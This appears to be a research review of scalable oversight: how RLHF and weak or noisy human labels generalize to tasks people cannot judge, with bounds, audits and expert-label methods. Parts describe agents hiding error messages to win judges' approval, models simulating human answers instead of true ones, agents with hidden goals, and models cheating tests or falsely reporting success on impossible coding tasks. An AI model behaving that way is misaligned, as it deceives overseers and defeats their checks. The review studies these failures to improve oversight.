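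In one example, an agent tries to install two programs, and the judge reads only the log. The agent can hide error messages. If the log does not mention the second program, the agent may have skipped the installation, or the installation may have failed and the agent hid the error. A judge who considers hiding unlikely will prefer this log to one that shows an error, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors.

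Lang and colleagues prove that this is one of two possible failures. Suppose that the course of events fully determines what the judge sees, and that the policy that looks best to the judge is not the best one. Compared with the best policy, the one that looks best must then either make the judge overestimate it more or sacrifice real reward to avoid being underestimated. An agent fails in the second way if, for example, it fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

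Knowing the judge's beliefs improves training but does not always make it succeed. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The judge's choices therefore reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values, and a reward function that favours suppressing messages can fit those choices perfectly. Without such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

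People's preferences also depend on their beliefs about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car will drive well after training. In the paper's experiment with human judges, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

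*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a judge's beliefs through a set of features, such as whether a proof is correct, because nobody could list a person's beliefs about every possible course of events. The judge's score is the sum of the features the judge believes are present, each weighted by how much the judge values it. The true score uses the features that are actually present.

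Suppose a judge scores proofs by adding points for correctness and clarity, but developers do not know how many points each is worth. The judge gives 10 points to an easy proof, which the judge accurately sees is correct but unclear. The judge gives 12 points to a hard proof that is clear but wrong, mistakenly believing it is correct. Developers who know what the judge believed about each proof can infer that correctness is worth 10 points and clarity 2, so the hard proof deserves only 2 points. They could not separate the two values if the judge had scored only proofs that seemed both correct and clear.

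Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the true features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features that judges believe they see in different observations. In the example, the hard proof's true features are the features the judge saw in it minus those the judge saw in the easy proof. Judges do not have to assess hard tasks correctly, as long as developers know what the judges believe.

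The calculation also required developers to know that the hard proof was wrong. With the theory, they can infer what people value from mistaken feedback, but only if they already know the true features. Knowing that people value correct proofs does not solve the problem when nobody can tell whether a proof is correct.

Lang and Forré propose that a large AI model's internal representations could supply the missing features. Developers would not have to know the judge's exact features, as long as a linear translation connects those features to the model's representations and also matches what the judge believes about each observation. The proposal is theoretical and depends on the model representing whether a proof is valid.

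## Training on easy tasks and relying on generalization

If capable models already represent whether a proof is valid, as Lang and Forré suggest they might, developers may not need labels for hard tasks. They could train only on human judgements of tasks where people are reliable, and hope that the model applies the same standard to tasks that people can't judge. This avoids the least reliable labels, but the model's behaviour on hard tasks depends entirely on how it generalizes from easy ones.

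### Dropping unreliable labels

Suppose developers keep only the tasks with d ≤ 0.5. In the symmetric example, the flip rate on these tasks is at most 0.35 and averages 0.20, compared with 0.50 on average for the tasks they drop. The correct label is the most common one on every remaining task, so a flexible learner with enough data gets them all right. The same is true in the approval example, where judges approve at most 35% of the remaining wrong answers.

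The remaining labels place no constraint on the harder half of the tasks. A learner trained on every label in the symmetric example is wrong on 25% of all tasks, which is the size of the zero-signal region. A learner trained only on the easier half could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 50% of all tasks. A stricter cut-off of d ≤ 0.2 would lower the highest flip rate to 0.17 but leave 80% of tasks without labels. The problem resembles extrapolating error rates to harder tasks, but here the learner must extrapolate the rule that separates right answers from wrong ones.

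### The correct answer and what a person would say

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes two rules that fit the easy labels equally well. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some actions would tamper with the camera instead of protecting the diamond. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so its internal state should contain information about it. Developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

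The reporter is trained on scenarios in which a weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens. Two very different reporters would answer every question in this data correctly. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions, and gives the answer a person would give after seeing them.

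For judgements of AI answers, the two rules are "accept correct answers" and "accept answers that most people would accept". In the approval example they compare as follows:

| Answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | Labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, any d | accepts | accepts | mostly "right" up to d = 0.5, then none |
| Wrong, d up to 0.5 | rejects | rejects | mostly "wrong" |
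| Wrong, d above 0.75 | rejects | accepts | none |

Neither adding more labels for easy tasks nor testing the model on unseen easy tasks would distinguish between the two rules.

Systematic errors in judging easy tasks give the human simulator an advantage over the translator, while unpredictable errors affect both equally. Suppose that 3% of easy answers are wrong but cite impressive sources, so judges always approve them. The simulator reproduces these labels and the translator does not, so with enough data, training favours the simulator. Dropping hard tasks therefore helps less if judges also make systematic errors on easy ones.

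A human simulator would be wrong on 25% of tasks in the symmetric example and 12.5% of answers in the approval example, the same as a learner trained on every label. Developers would therefore lose nothing by dropping the hard labels if the model became a human simulator, but a model that generalizes badly could do worse than either rule.

Developers could try to influence which rule a model learns by changing which one training finds more easily. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of such proposals, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A direct translator's answers should vary more because they draw on information that is not in the video. But a reporter could also produce varied answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed and describing some possible situation that fits the video. Its answers would be no more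 accurate, and it might be simpler than a direct translator. Counterexamples like this show that a training method could fail, but not how often real networks learn to simulate people.

### Easy-to-hard experiments

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how much easy labels help on hard questions. Their questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They compared a model trained on easy questions with one trained on equally many hard questions and one without any training examples, and tested all three on hard questions. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered:

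(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right without training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, then easy training recovers 80% of the gap between no training and hard training. With eight or ten easy examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70B recovered between 70% and 100% of this gap across six human measures of difficulty. Trivially simple examples in the right format gave different results, so the model was not just learning the format. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, possibly through an internal representation of truth that works at every level of difficulty.

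To test the case for dropping noisy labels, they also mislabelled hard questions twice as often as easy ones. Training on easy data gave better results on hard questions than training on hard data once at least 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. The symmetric example is well past that point, with average flip rates of 20% in its easy half and 50% in its hard half.

Recovery fell as the difficulty gap widened, from 74% on college-level questions after eighth-grade examples to 57% after third-grade ones. The researchers could not rule out that the model had already seen some test questions. They also had to use questions whose answers people already know. A model that simulates a well-informed person would do as well on these as one that reports the truth, so high recovery doesn't show which rule the model learned.

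In chess, the best move can differ from the move a person would play. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used OpenAI models whose pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. They trained these models to find the best move in easy puzzles, with rating limits between 800 and 1300. Accuracy rose on puzzles overall but not on those rated 2000 or higher. On these harder puzzles, the models may have kept predicting what a strong player would do, or they may have been unable to find the best move.

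Later studies disagree about how well training on easy tasks generalizes to harder ones. Kordi and colleagues divided each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Accuracy improved mostly on neighbouring levels, and on more distant levels it sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. On one set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on nearby levels, but their accuracy fell quickly from the middle level upwards. Results also depended on the model family. On school arithmetic, Qwen models generalized moderately well, while Llama models hardly generalized at all.

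Those levels measure difficulty for AI models, but developers who drop unreliable labels would sort tasks by difficulty for people. The two are only weakly correlated, as described earlier, so a set of tasks that people find easy should include many that models find hard. Training on that set should then require less extreme extrapolation than in Kordi and colleagues' experiment. This helps only if the correlation is also weak for tasks beyond human ability.

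The training method may also explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 small problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems. Kordi and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which found that reward models trained on easy tasks can generalize to harder ones even where models trained to produce answers do not. In that study, reinforcement learning on easy tasks alone could outperform training on all tasks. This is encouraging for human feedback because a reward model that stays accurate on hard tasks could replace human judges on those tasks.

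Developers can use written instructions as well as labels to convey which rule they want. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a small model to find violations of coding rules that are easy to detect, and tested it on rules that are harder to detect. Each prompt described the relevant rule, and performance on the harder rules improved. A model trained on the same 50,000 examples with only a generic instruction to find problems scored zero on the harder rules. Scoring required the model to identify the right kind of violation, which may explain part of this difference. Developers could similarly instruct a model to judge correctness rather than popularity, but a human simulator could follow the same instruction by giving the answer a person would call correct.

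### Weak supervisors and strong students

Easy-to-hard training withholds the labels for hard tasks. In weak-to-strong training, a supervisor less capable than the model labels every task, including those it gets wrong. Burns and colleagues used small language models in place of human judges:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on those labels.
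3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find the highest accuracy it can reach.

The performance gap recovered is the student's improvement over its supervisor, divided by the improvement that correct labels would have given. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time, and training the student on correct labels would have raised that to 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

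On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. In chess, students recovered amounts ranging from almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors to more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to human feedback, but its "correct" labels were people's choices between AI responses. The experiment measured how well a student learned what people prefer, so a student that predicted people's choices perfectly, including their mistakes, would have recovered the whole performance gap. Even a much better result would not have shown that the student could correct errors people share.

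Burns and colleagues improved the results on language benchmarks by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term strengthens whichever rule the student already favours. This helps if that rule is to answer correctly, but the term would equally strengthen a tendency to answer as people would.

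Dropping unreliable labels helped much less. Keeping just the 5 to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about improved the student only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy. The benefit disappeared at 70 to 80% accuracy. Generalized cross-entropy, the robust loss described earlier, did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy.

### Whether the simulated errors resemble human ones

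With unlimited data, a flexible student would reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly and recover none of the gap. The gains therefore depend on the student not learning the supervisor's errors. In reward modelling, when students were much larger than their supervisors, their accuracy often peaked well before the end of a single pass through the data and then fell. On language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but identifying the peak requires correct labels.

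Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. This is hopeful, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to human supervisors. Little in their students' training would have taught them how a small language model goes wrong, whereas training on human writing is likely to teach a model how people judge things. The mistakes people make on tasks beyond their ability may also differ from those of a small model. Chong and colleagues' experiment with tweets, described earlier, supports the warning, since their language model learned human label errors much more readily than random ones.

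"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the concern that the pretraining data probably contained many of the answers, at least indirectly. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to bring out with weak labels. The paper partially tests this by training an image model called DINO on labels from AlexNet, a much weaker model. DINO had seen no labels during pretraining but still became substantially more accurate than AlexNet, so the knowledge that mattered was not in any labels it had seen. The test is only partial because people can easily check whether a photograph shows a dog.

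Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, made the supervisor's task unfamiliar as well as difficult. They trained AlexNet, the supervisor, on ordinary photographs, had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, and trained DINO, the student, on those labels. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student was less accurate than its supervisor. They propose RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted combination of several supervisors' labels and learns the weights during training. It begins with the examples on which all supervisors agree. The table gives accuracy in percent for the images and, for the comparisons, how often GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the trained model's responses.

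| Task | Supervisor | Student | Student with RAVEN | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Unfamiliar images, average of three datasets | 45.6 | 46.8 | 51.5 | 81.2 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness, supervisor trained on helpfulness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

On unfamiliar images, the student's advantage over its supervisor almost disappears. RAVEN restores some of it, usually by giving the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. But each supervisor's weight is the same for every example, and no choice of weights can correct an error that all supervisors make. The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Jeon and colleagues doubt that such differences capture the variety of human annotators, particularly in fields that require expertise.

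Training only on the examples where supervisors agreed is another way of keeping the easy labels. This gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.8% when the same combination of supervisors labelled every example. The gain is negligible, perhaps because supervisors can agree on a wrong label.

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses "supervision drift" to mean a change in how features relate to weak labels across experimental conditions. In a case study on gene activity, it found that developers can use unstable features as a sign that a model will not transfer, without needing clean labels. This check might detect a student that relies on accidental patterns, but it could miss a human simulator, because the features that persuade people may be as stable as those of correct answers.

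### When a student can correct its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student corrects its teacher's errors or learns to label examples that the teacher skipped. (This is a different Lang from the one who studied human beliefs.) Every example has neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and a student is robust at an example if it gives all the neighbours the same label. If the examples that the teacher mislabels have many neighbours that it labels correctly, a robust student can't copy the teacher's errors without also getting those neighbours wrong.

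Their central condition is called expansion. A set B expands to a set A, with constants c and q, if, for every subset that makes up more than a share q of B, the subset's neighbours make up a share of A more than c times the subset's share of B. The condition only has to hold for subsets that correspond to a classifier the student could learn.

For correcting errors, the correctly labelled examples of a class must expand to the mislabelled ones. Let α be the share of the class that the teacher mislabels, which has to be below one half. If the student is robust everywhere and does not disagree with the labels too often, its true error rate on this class is at most

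rate of disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2).

In the approval example, most judges approve the wrong answers with d > 0.75, which are a quarter of all wrong answers. If the teacher's label is the majority mark, then α = 0.25. With c close to 1, a robust student that disagrees with 25% of these labels has an error rate of at most about 12.5%, half the teacher's. With c = 0, the bound is 50%, which is trivial because it is just the sum of the disagreement rate and the teacher's error rate.

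When errors fill a whole region of hard tasks, c can easily be zero. Suppose that neighbouring answers never differ in difficulty by more than 0.05. Then the 93% of correctly labelled wrong answers with d below 0.70 have no mislabelled neighbours. The student can copy all of the teacher's errors and still be robust except in a narrow band around d = 0.75. If the same number of errors were scattered evenly among correct labels, a robust student could not copy them.

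If the hard labels are dropped, a second theorem applies, which covers examples that the teacher skips. If developers keep only tasks with d ≤ 0.5, all majority marks on these tasks are correct. For a robust student, the error rate on the other tasks is then at most q or the rate of disagreement on easy tasks divided by c, whichever is larger. With q = 0.02, c = 0.5 and 2% disagreement, the bound is 4%. But this theorem requires the hard answers to expand to the easy ones. If neighbours differ in d by at most 0.05, answers to tasks beyond d = 0.55, which make up 90% of the unlabelled tasks, have no easy neighbours. The theorem would then require q to be at least 0.9, so it could not guarantee an error rate below 90%.

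Expansion could still hold if the student's features put hard and easy tasks close together. For example, a long proof and a short one might be neighbours if both contain the same kind of invalid step. The student would also have to treat the two proofs alike despite their difference in difficulty. The theorem states precisely what generalization would require, but it does not show that the student is likely to have such features.

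Lang and colleagues tested their theory on film reviews. The teacher labelled a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and skipped the rest. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule exactly and learn nothing about other reviews, much like a human simulator. A linear classifier on features from a pretrained sentence model could not fit the rule perfectly. The table gives its highest error rates over five runs:

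| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's error on skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. It did much better than guessing on the reviews the teacher had skipped. Measured expansion was also higher for negative reviews (0.85) than for positive ones (0.50), as the theory predicts.

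Developers can estimate expansion from a finite sample, although finding the worst subset is computationally hard and the experiment used an approximation. The estimate also requires true labels to separate the teacher's correct labels from its errors. Developers have true labels for film reviews but not for tasks on which people are unreliable.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and calibration, and concludes that the weak model must generalize well and be well calibrated. It also advises against training the student for too long. Human judges may not be well calibrated on hard tasks, since they can become more confident in wrong answers.

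### Predicting generalization that nobody can check

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers to the hard tasks and could measure how well the student generalized. Bowkis and colleagues ask what developers should do when they can't measure this. They consider a plan to automate research on AI alignment, in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. The result would be an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden goal.

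Producing this estimate involves fuzzy tasks like those described earlier, and it requires combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are wrong if it is false, the chance is at least 10%. An assessment that treats the errors as independent could therefore be badly overconfident, even if the uncertainty reported in each paper is correct.

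In most fields, later research would expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety assessments lack this protection because an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The agents would have to do these tasks well the first time. Training on human approval doesn't teach them to, because approval doesn't show that the work is correct.

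One alternative is to train on a proxy, a related task that is easier to judge. For example, developers who want agents to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that predicts these results well may have learned what makes models honest or, if the tests don't reliably measure honesty, only what makes models pass them. Checking which it learned would require judging the experiments it designs, which people can't do reliably. Developers must therefore predict how well the training will generalize, using a theory or other evidence.

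The experiments give some grounds for optimism. Hase and colleagues found that the supervision gap recovered stayed near 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In Burns and colleagues' study, larger students recovered more of the gap on language benchmarks and copied fewer errors. If models represent correct answers more clearly as they grow, easy labels might be enough to select the right rule. Burns and colleagues also found that training on weak labels can make the correct answer easier to read from a model's internal state. A linear classifier fitted to that state with correct labels was right 72% of the time before this training and 78% after it. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

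However, the trend with difficulty is the opposite of the trend with model size. Recovery fell as the gap between training and test questions widened, and the student's advantage nearly vanished on unfamiliar images. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' reports on two 2026 models given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Good behaviour on tasks that a model can complete evidently doesn't guarantee honest reports on tasks that it can't, though impossible tasks are an extreme case.

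Some people expect reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks to produce good judgement on fuzzy ones too. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as holding this view. They accept that models already write well, but attribute this to people's ability to judge writing reliably and so give useful feedback on it. If so, success at writing is weak evidence of how well models will do on tasks where human feedback is misleading.

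They are less worried about ordinary differences between training and use, because developers can continue training on data from deployment. This works if the new tasks are merely unfamiliar to the model. If the tasks are also harder for people to judge, continued training on human labels brings back the errors that developers wanted to avoid.

Bowkis and colleagues recommend developing a better theory of generalization, or improving people's ability to judge the hard task, for instance through debate between AI systems. To test either approach, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge and laypeople can't, or research problems solved after a model's training data ends. Developers could train a model on laypeople's labels for easy tasks, then test it on questions that most laypeople get wrong and experts get right. A model that gives the laypeople's answers has failed the test. A model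 that gives the experts' answers may be reporting the truth or simulating an expert, and these would produce different answers only on questions that experts also get wrong. Recently solved research problems are a stronger test because many experts may have expected a different answer before the solution appeared.

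## Audits, bounds and assisted judgement

Developers can't tell from noisy labels alone how well a model generalizes to hard tasks. A few correct answers, or even a rough estimate of how often judges err, can narrow the possibilities considerably. How much this information helps depends on whether the people who supply it are right about the hardest tasks.

### Bounds on the share of right answers

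Developers who don't know the judges' exact error rates can still work out every conclusion that fits what they do know. Molinari (2008), in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, developed this approach for surveys and applied it to data on pension plans. It relates the shares of recorded answers to the true shares through linear equations whose coefficients are the entries of the transition matrix. Researchers restrict the matrix using what they know about it, and all the solutions that remain form an identification region, which more data of the same kind cannot shrink.

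In the approval example at d = 0.9, half of the answers are right and judges approve 77% of them. Suppose developers know that judges reject 5% of right answers. The share of right answers, s, then satisfies

0.77 = 0.95s + e₋(1 − s), so s = (0.77 − e₋)/(0.95 − e₋).

If e₋, the rate at which judges approve wrong answers, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.65, then s lies between 0.12/0.30 = 40% and 0.72/0.90 = 80%. If e₊ could also be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20, the upper limit rises to 96%.

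*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a later survey by Molinari, contrasts bounds of this kind with robust statistics. Robust statistics involves choosing in advance an estimator that errors will not affect much, which is also the idea behind robust losses. Bounds show what can still be learned from the data already collected.

The bounds are guaranteed to contain the true value only if the restrictions are correct. If experts underestimated how easily hard answers fool people and set the ceiling on e₋ at 0.50, the range would be 60 to 80%, which excludes the true value.

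### What a rising error curve adds

One plausible restriction is that judges never make fewer errors on harder tasks. If developers know only that e₋ is 0.05 on the easiest tasks, this restriction adds nothing, because they already knew that e₋ is at least 0.05 at d = 0.9. If they have measured e₋ up to d = 0.5, where it is 0.35, the range for the share of right answers narrows from 40–80% to 40–70%. The restriction sets a minimum for e₋ on harder tasks but no maximum, so the lower end of the range still depends on the assumed ceiling of 0.65. Without that ceiling, e₋ could be as high as 0.77 and every answer could be wrong.

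Developers may also be unable to decide whether to accept a single answer. Suppose an answer at d = 0.9 has a 70% approval rate. If e₋ is between 0.35 and 0.65, the chance that the answer is right is between 17% and 58%.

An assumption about the answers may help more than an assumption about the judges. *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error* (2009) calculates bounds on poverty rates in ten European countries from a limit on how often the data misclassify people as poor or not poor. It also uses monotone instrumental variables, which are assumed to move the average outcome in only one direction. Difficulty could be such a variable if the share of right answers never rises with d. Half of the answers to the easiest tasks are right, so at most half of those at d = 0.9 would be, and the range would shrink to 40–50%. But tasks that are hard for people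 are not always hard for AI models, so a model could well do better on tasks that judges find harder.

### Auditing wrong answers

Developers can narrow the range by measuring e₋ on answers known to be wrong, as described earlier. Suppose judges approve 59% of the audited answers at d = 0.9 and developers still know that e₊ is 0.05. The table shows the ranges based on 95% confidence intervals for e₋:

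| Audited wrong answers | Range for e₋ | Range for the share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 to 0.65 (assumed) | 40% to 80% |
| 100 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 32% to 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.62 | 45% to 54% |

Auditing 100 answers gives a lower limit below the one obtained without an audit, because the confidence interval for e₋ extends above 0.65. Developers who trust 0.65 as a ceiling on e₋ can combine it with the audit and get a range of 40 to 61%.

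Audits have to be much larger on hard tasks. At d = 0.9, an error of one percentage point in e₋ changes the estimated share of right answers by 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 points on the easiest tasks. The rate e₋ is also harder to estimate near one half, so the same precision takes about 32 times as many audited answers at d = 0.9 as at d = 0.

A large audit can also give a precise but wrong result if experts fail to recognize some wrong answers. Suppose experts recognize only half of the wrong answers at d = 0.9, and judges approve 40% of the recognized ones and 78% of the others. An audit of 1,000 recognized answers would then put e₋ near 0.40 and the share of right answers between 65% and 69%, although the true share is 50%.

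Bounds can allow for this kind of error if developers can put an upper limit on how common it is. Molinari's survey describes work by Horowitz and Manski (1995) on data in which some observations are unreliable. Suppose experts grade a very large random sample and mark half of the answers right, but up to 10% of their verdicts may be unreliable. If right and wrong answers are equally likely to get unreliable verdicts, the true share of right answers is between 44% and 56%. Without that assumption, it is between 40% and 60%. Grading more answers would not narrow either range. The wider range is safer when experts find wrong answers harder to judge than right ones.

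### Combining expert verdicts with ordinary labels

If experts can grade any answer, developers could have them grade a random sample instead of using only known wrong answers. At d = 0.9, grading 100 answers would narrow the share of right answers to between about 40% and 60%. Judges' marks on many other answers can make this estimate more precise. Using these marks reduces the number of expert verdicts needed by 81% on the easiest tasks in the approval example, but by only 18% at d = 0.9, because the marks there are much less informative about which answers are right.

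*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, from July 2026, proposes an estimator, PA-DSL, for a common arrangement with three levels of labelling. An automated classifier scores every item, people label a random sample of the items, and an expert adjudicates some of that sample. The estimator first learns to predict the expert's verdict from the score, the human labels and other features. For an item that the expert has judged, it then calculates

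corrected value = prediction + (verdict − prediction) / probability of adjudication.

Sampled items that the expert does not judge keep their predicted value. Suppose the prediction is 0.8 for a wrong answer that had a 25% chance of going to the expert. Its corrected value is 0.8 + (0 − 0.8)/0.25 = −2.4 if the expert judged it and 0.8 if not. Neither number makes sense as a label, but their probability-weighted average is 0.25 × (−2.4) + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, the correct value. A second correction of the same form extends the result from the sample to all items.

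The estimate uses the human labels only to predict the expert's verdict, so it remains unbiased even if the labels' errors increase with difficulty and judges share those errors. If the labels predict the verdict poorly, the estimate becomes less precise.

The paper tests PA-DSL by estimating the relationship between a feature and the true label in simulations with 50,000 items. People labelled 10% of the items. Estimators that treated the automated scores, one person's labels or the majority label as correct were so biased that their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. PA-DSL's intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

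When labels were good, its root-mean-square error was 17% lower than that of an estimator using only the expert's verdicts. The reduction was 10% in a more realistic case and only 1% in the hardest case, which had a weak classifier, unreliable labellers and few adjudicated items. On Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, the reduction was 15%, but the "truth" there was an estimate from other crowdworkers' labels.

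Developers must know the probability that each item enters the sample and the probability that the expert then reviews it, and both must be above zero. Sending the expert only the cases on which labellers disagree breaks this requirement. At d = 0.9 in the approval example, two judges who err independently agree in approving 35% of wrong answers, and the expert would never see them. The paper therefore recommends reviewing some of the cases on which labellers agree. An undocumented selection of "interesting" cases would also break the requirement, because nobody could reconstruct the probabilities.

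PA-DSL also assumes the expert's verdict is correct. In one simulation, the expert was wrong on 5% of items, with errors three times as common on one side of the main feature as on the other. Coverage, the share of intervals containing the true value, fell from 94% to 78%. More data would lower coverage further, because the intervals would narrow around a biased estimate.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

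Developers with a fixed budget must decide how many expert labels to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using a small language model's answers as cheap labels and the benchmarks' correct answers as expensive ones. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on cheap labels and then on expensive ones. The table shows the larger model's best accuracy on three sets of questions when a cheap label costs a tenth as much as an expensive one. Budgets are given as the number of expensive labels they could buy.

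| Budget | Accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes by labelling budget. With a very small budget, developers should buy cheap labels because the model would learn too little from the few good ones they could afford. With a medium budget, they should buy cheap labels until more would hardly help, then spend the rest on good ones. With a large budget, it is best to buy only good labels.

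Adding two examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to five points at the same cost. Larger models also needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten training examples, the minimum its developer allowed. Mallen and Belrose interpret such results as elicitation, in which a few labels bring out knowledge the model already has.

These prices understate the value of good labels when errors rise with difficulty. In the approval example, good labels are worth most on tasks beyond d = 0.75, where extra marks from judges don't correct the learner's mistakes. Uncertainty sampling is one way to find such tasks. It trains the model on cheap labels, then buys good labels for the examples on which the model is least certain. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 but made no difference at the other budgets.

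Uncertainty sampling would work well in the approval example, where a model trained on the marks predicts approval rates between 35% and 65% for wrong answers beyond d = 0.5. These make up a quarter of all answers and include every answer the model gets wrong. But if 95% of judges approve a persuasive wrong answer, the model will be confident about it, and uncertainty sampling will not select it for review.

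Trusted labels can also help find cheap labels that need rechecking. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each comparison made a reward model worse at predicting a small trusted set. They reversed about 7% of the labels in a dataset to favour longer responses, and used a trusted set in which the better response was short. Their method detected the reversed labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors. In the original dataset, human annotators judged 47 of 100 comparisons it flagged to be mislabelled. The trusted set must be free of the bias in question, or the method will count biased labels as helpful.

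The same applies to training on a mixture of labels. Mallen and Belrose used correct labels throughout and say it is unclear how well their setting represents tasks that challenge human experts. If experts also approve most wrong answers to the hardest tasks, a second stage of training on their labels will reinforce the model's mistakes.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

On some tasks, no single expert can identify the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from complementary labels, which state that a particular answer is wrong. For each multiple-choice question, developers pick one option at random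 and ask a specialist in the relevant field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label; otherwise it gets a complementary one.

A right answer never matches an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out, while a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of complementary labels that the system's answers avoid, its accuracy is therefore

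A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 0.90, accuracy is 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 70%. A complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one. With K options and accuracy A, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about four in this example, but 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tested the estimator with labels they generated from known answers. On medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the full answer key. On mathematics questions, the average was 48.4%, compared with 44.2% from the full key, and estimates varied widely between runs. Combining complementary and ordinary labels usually gave more stable estimates. The researchers also used complementary labels to guide two programs that design AI agents automatically, and the resulting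 agents did better than manually designed ones on three benchmarks.

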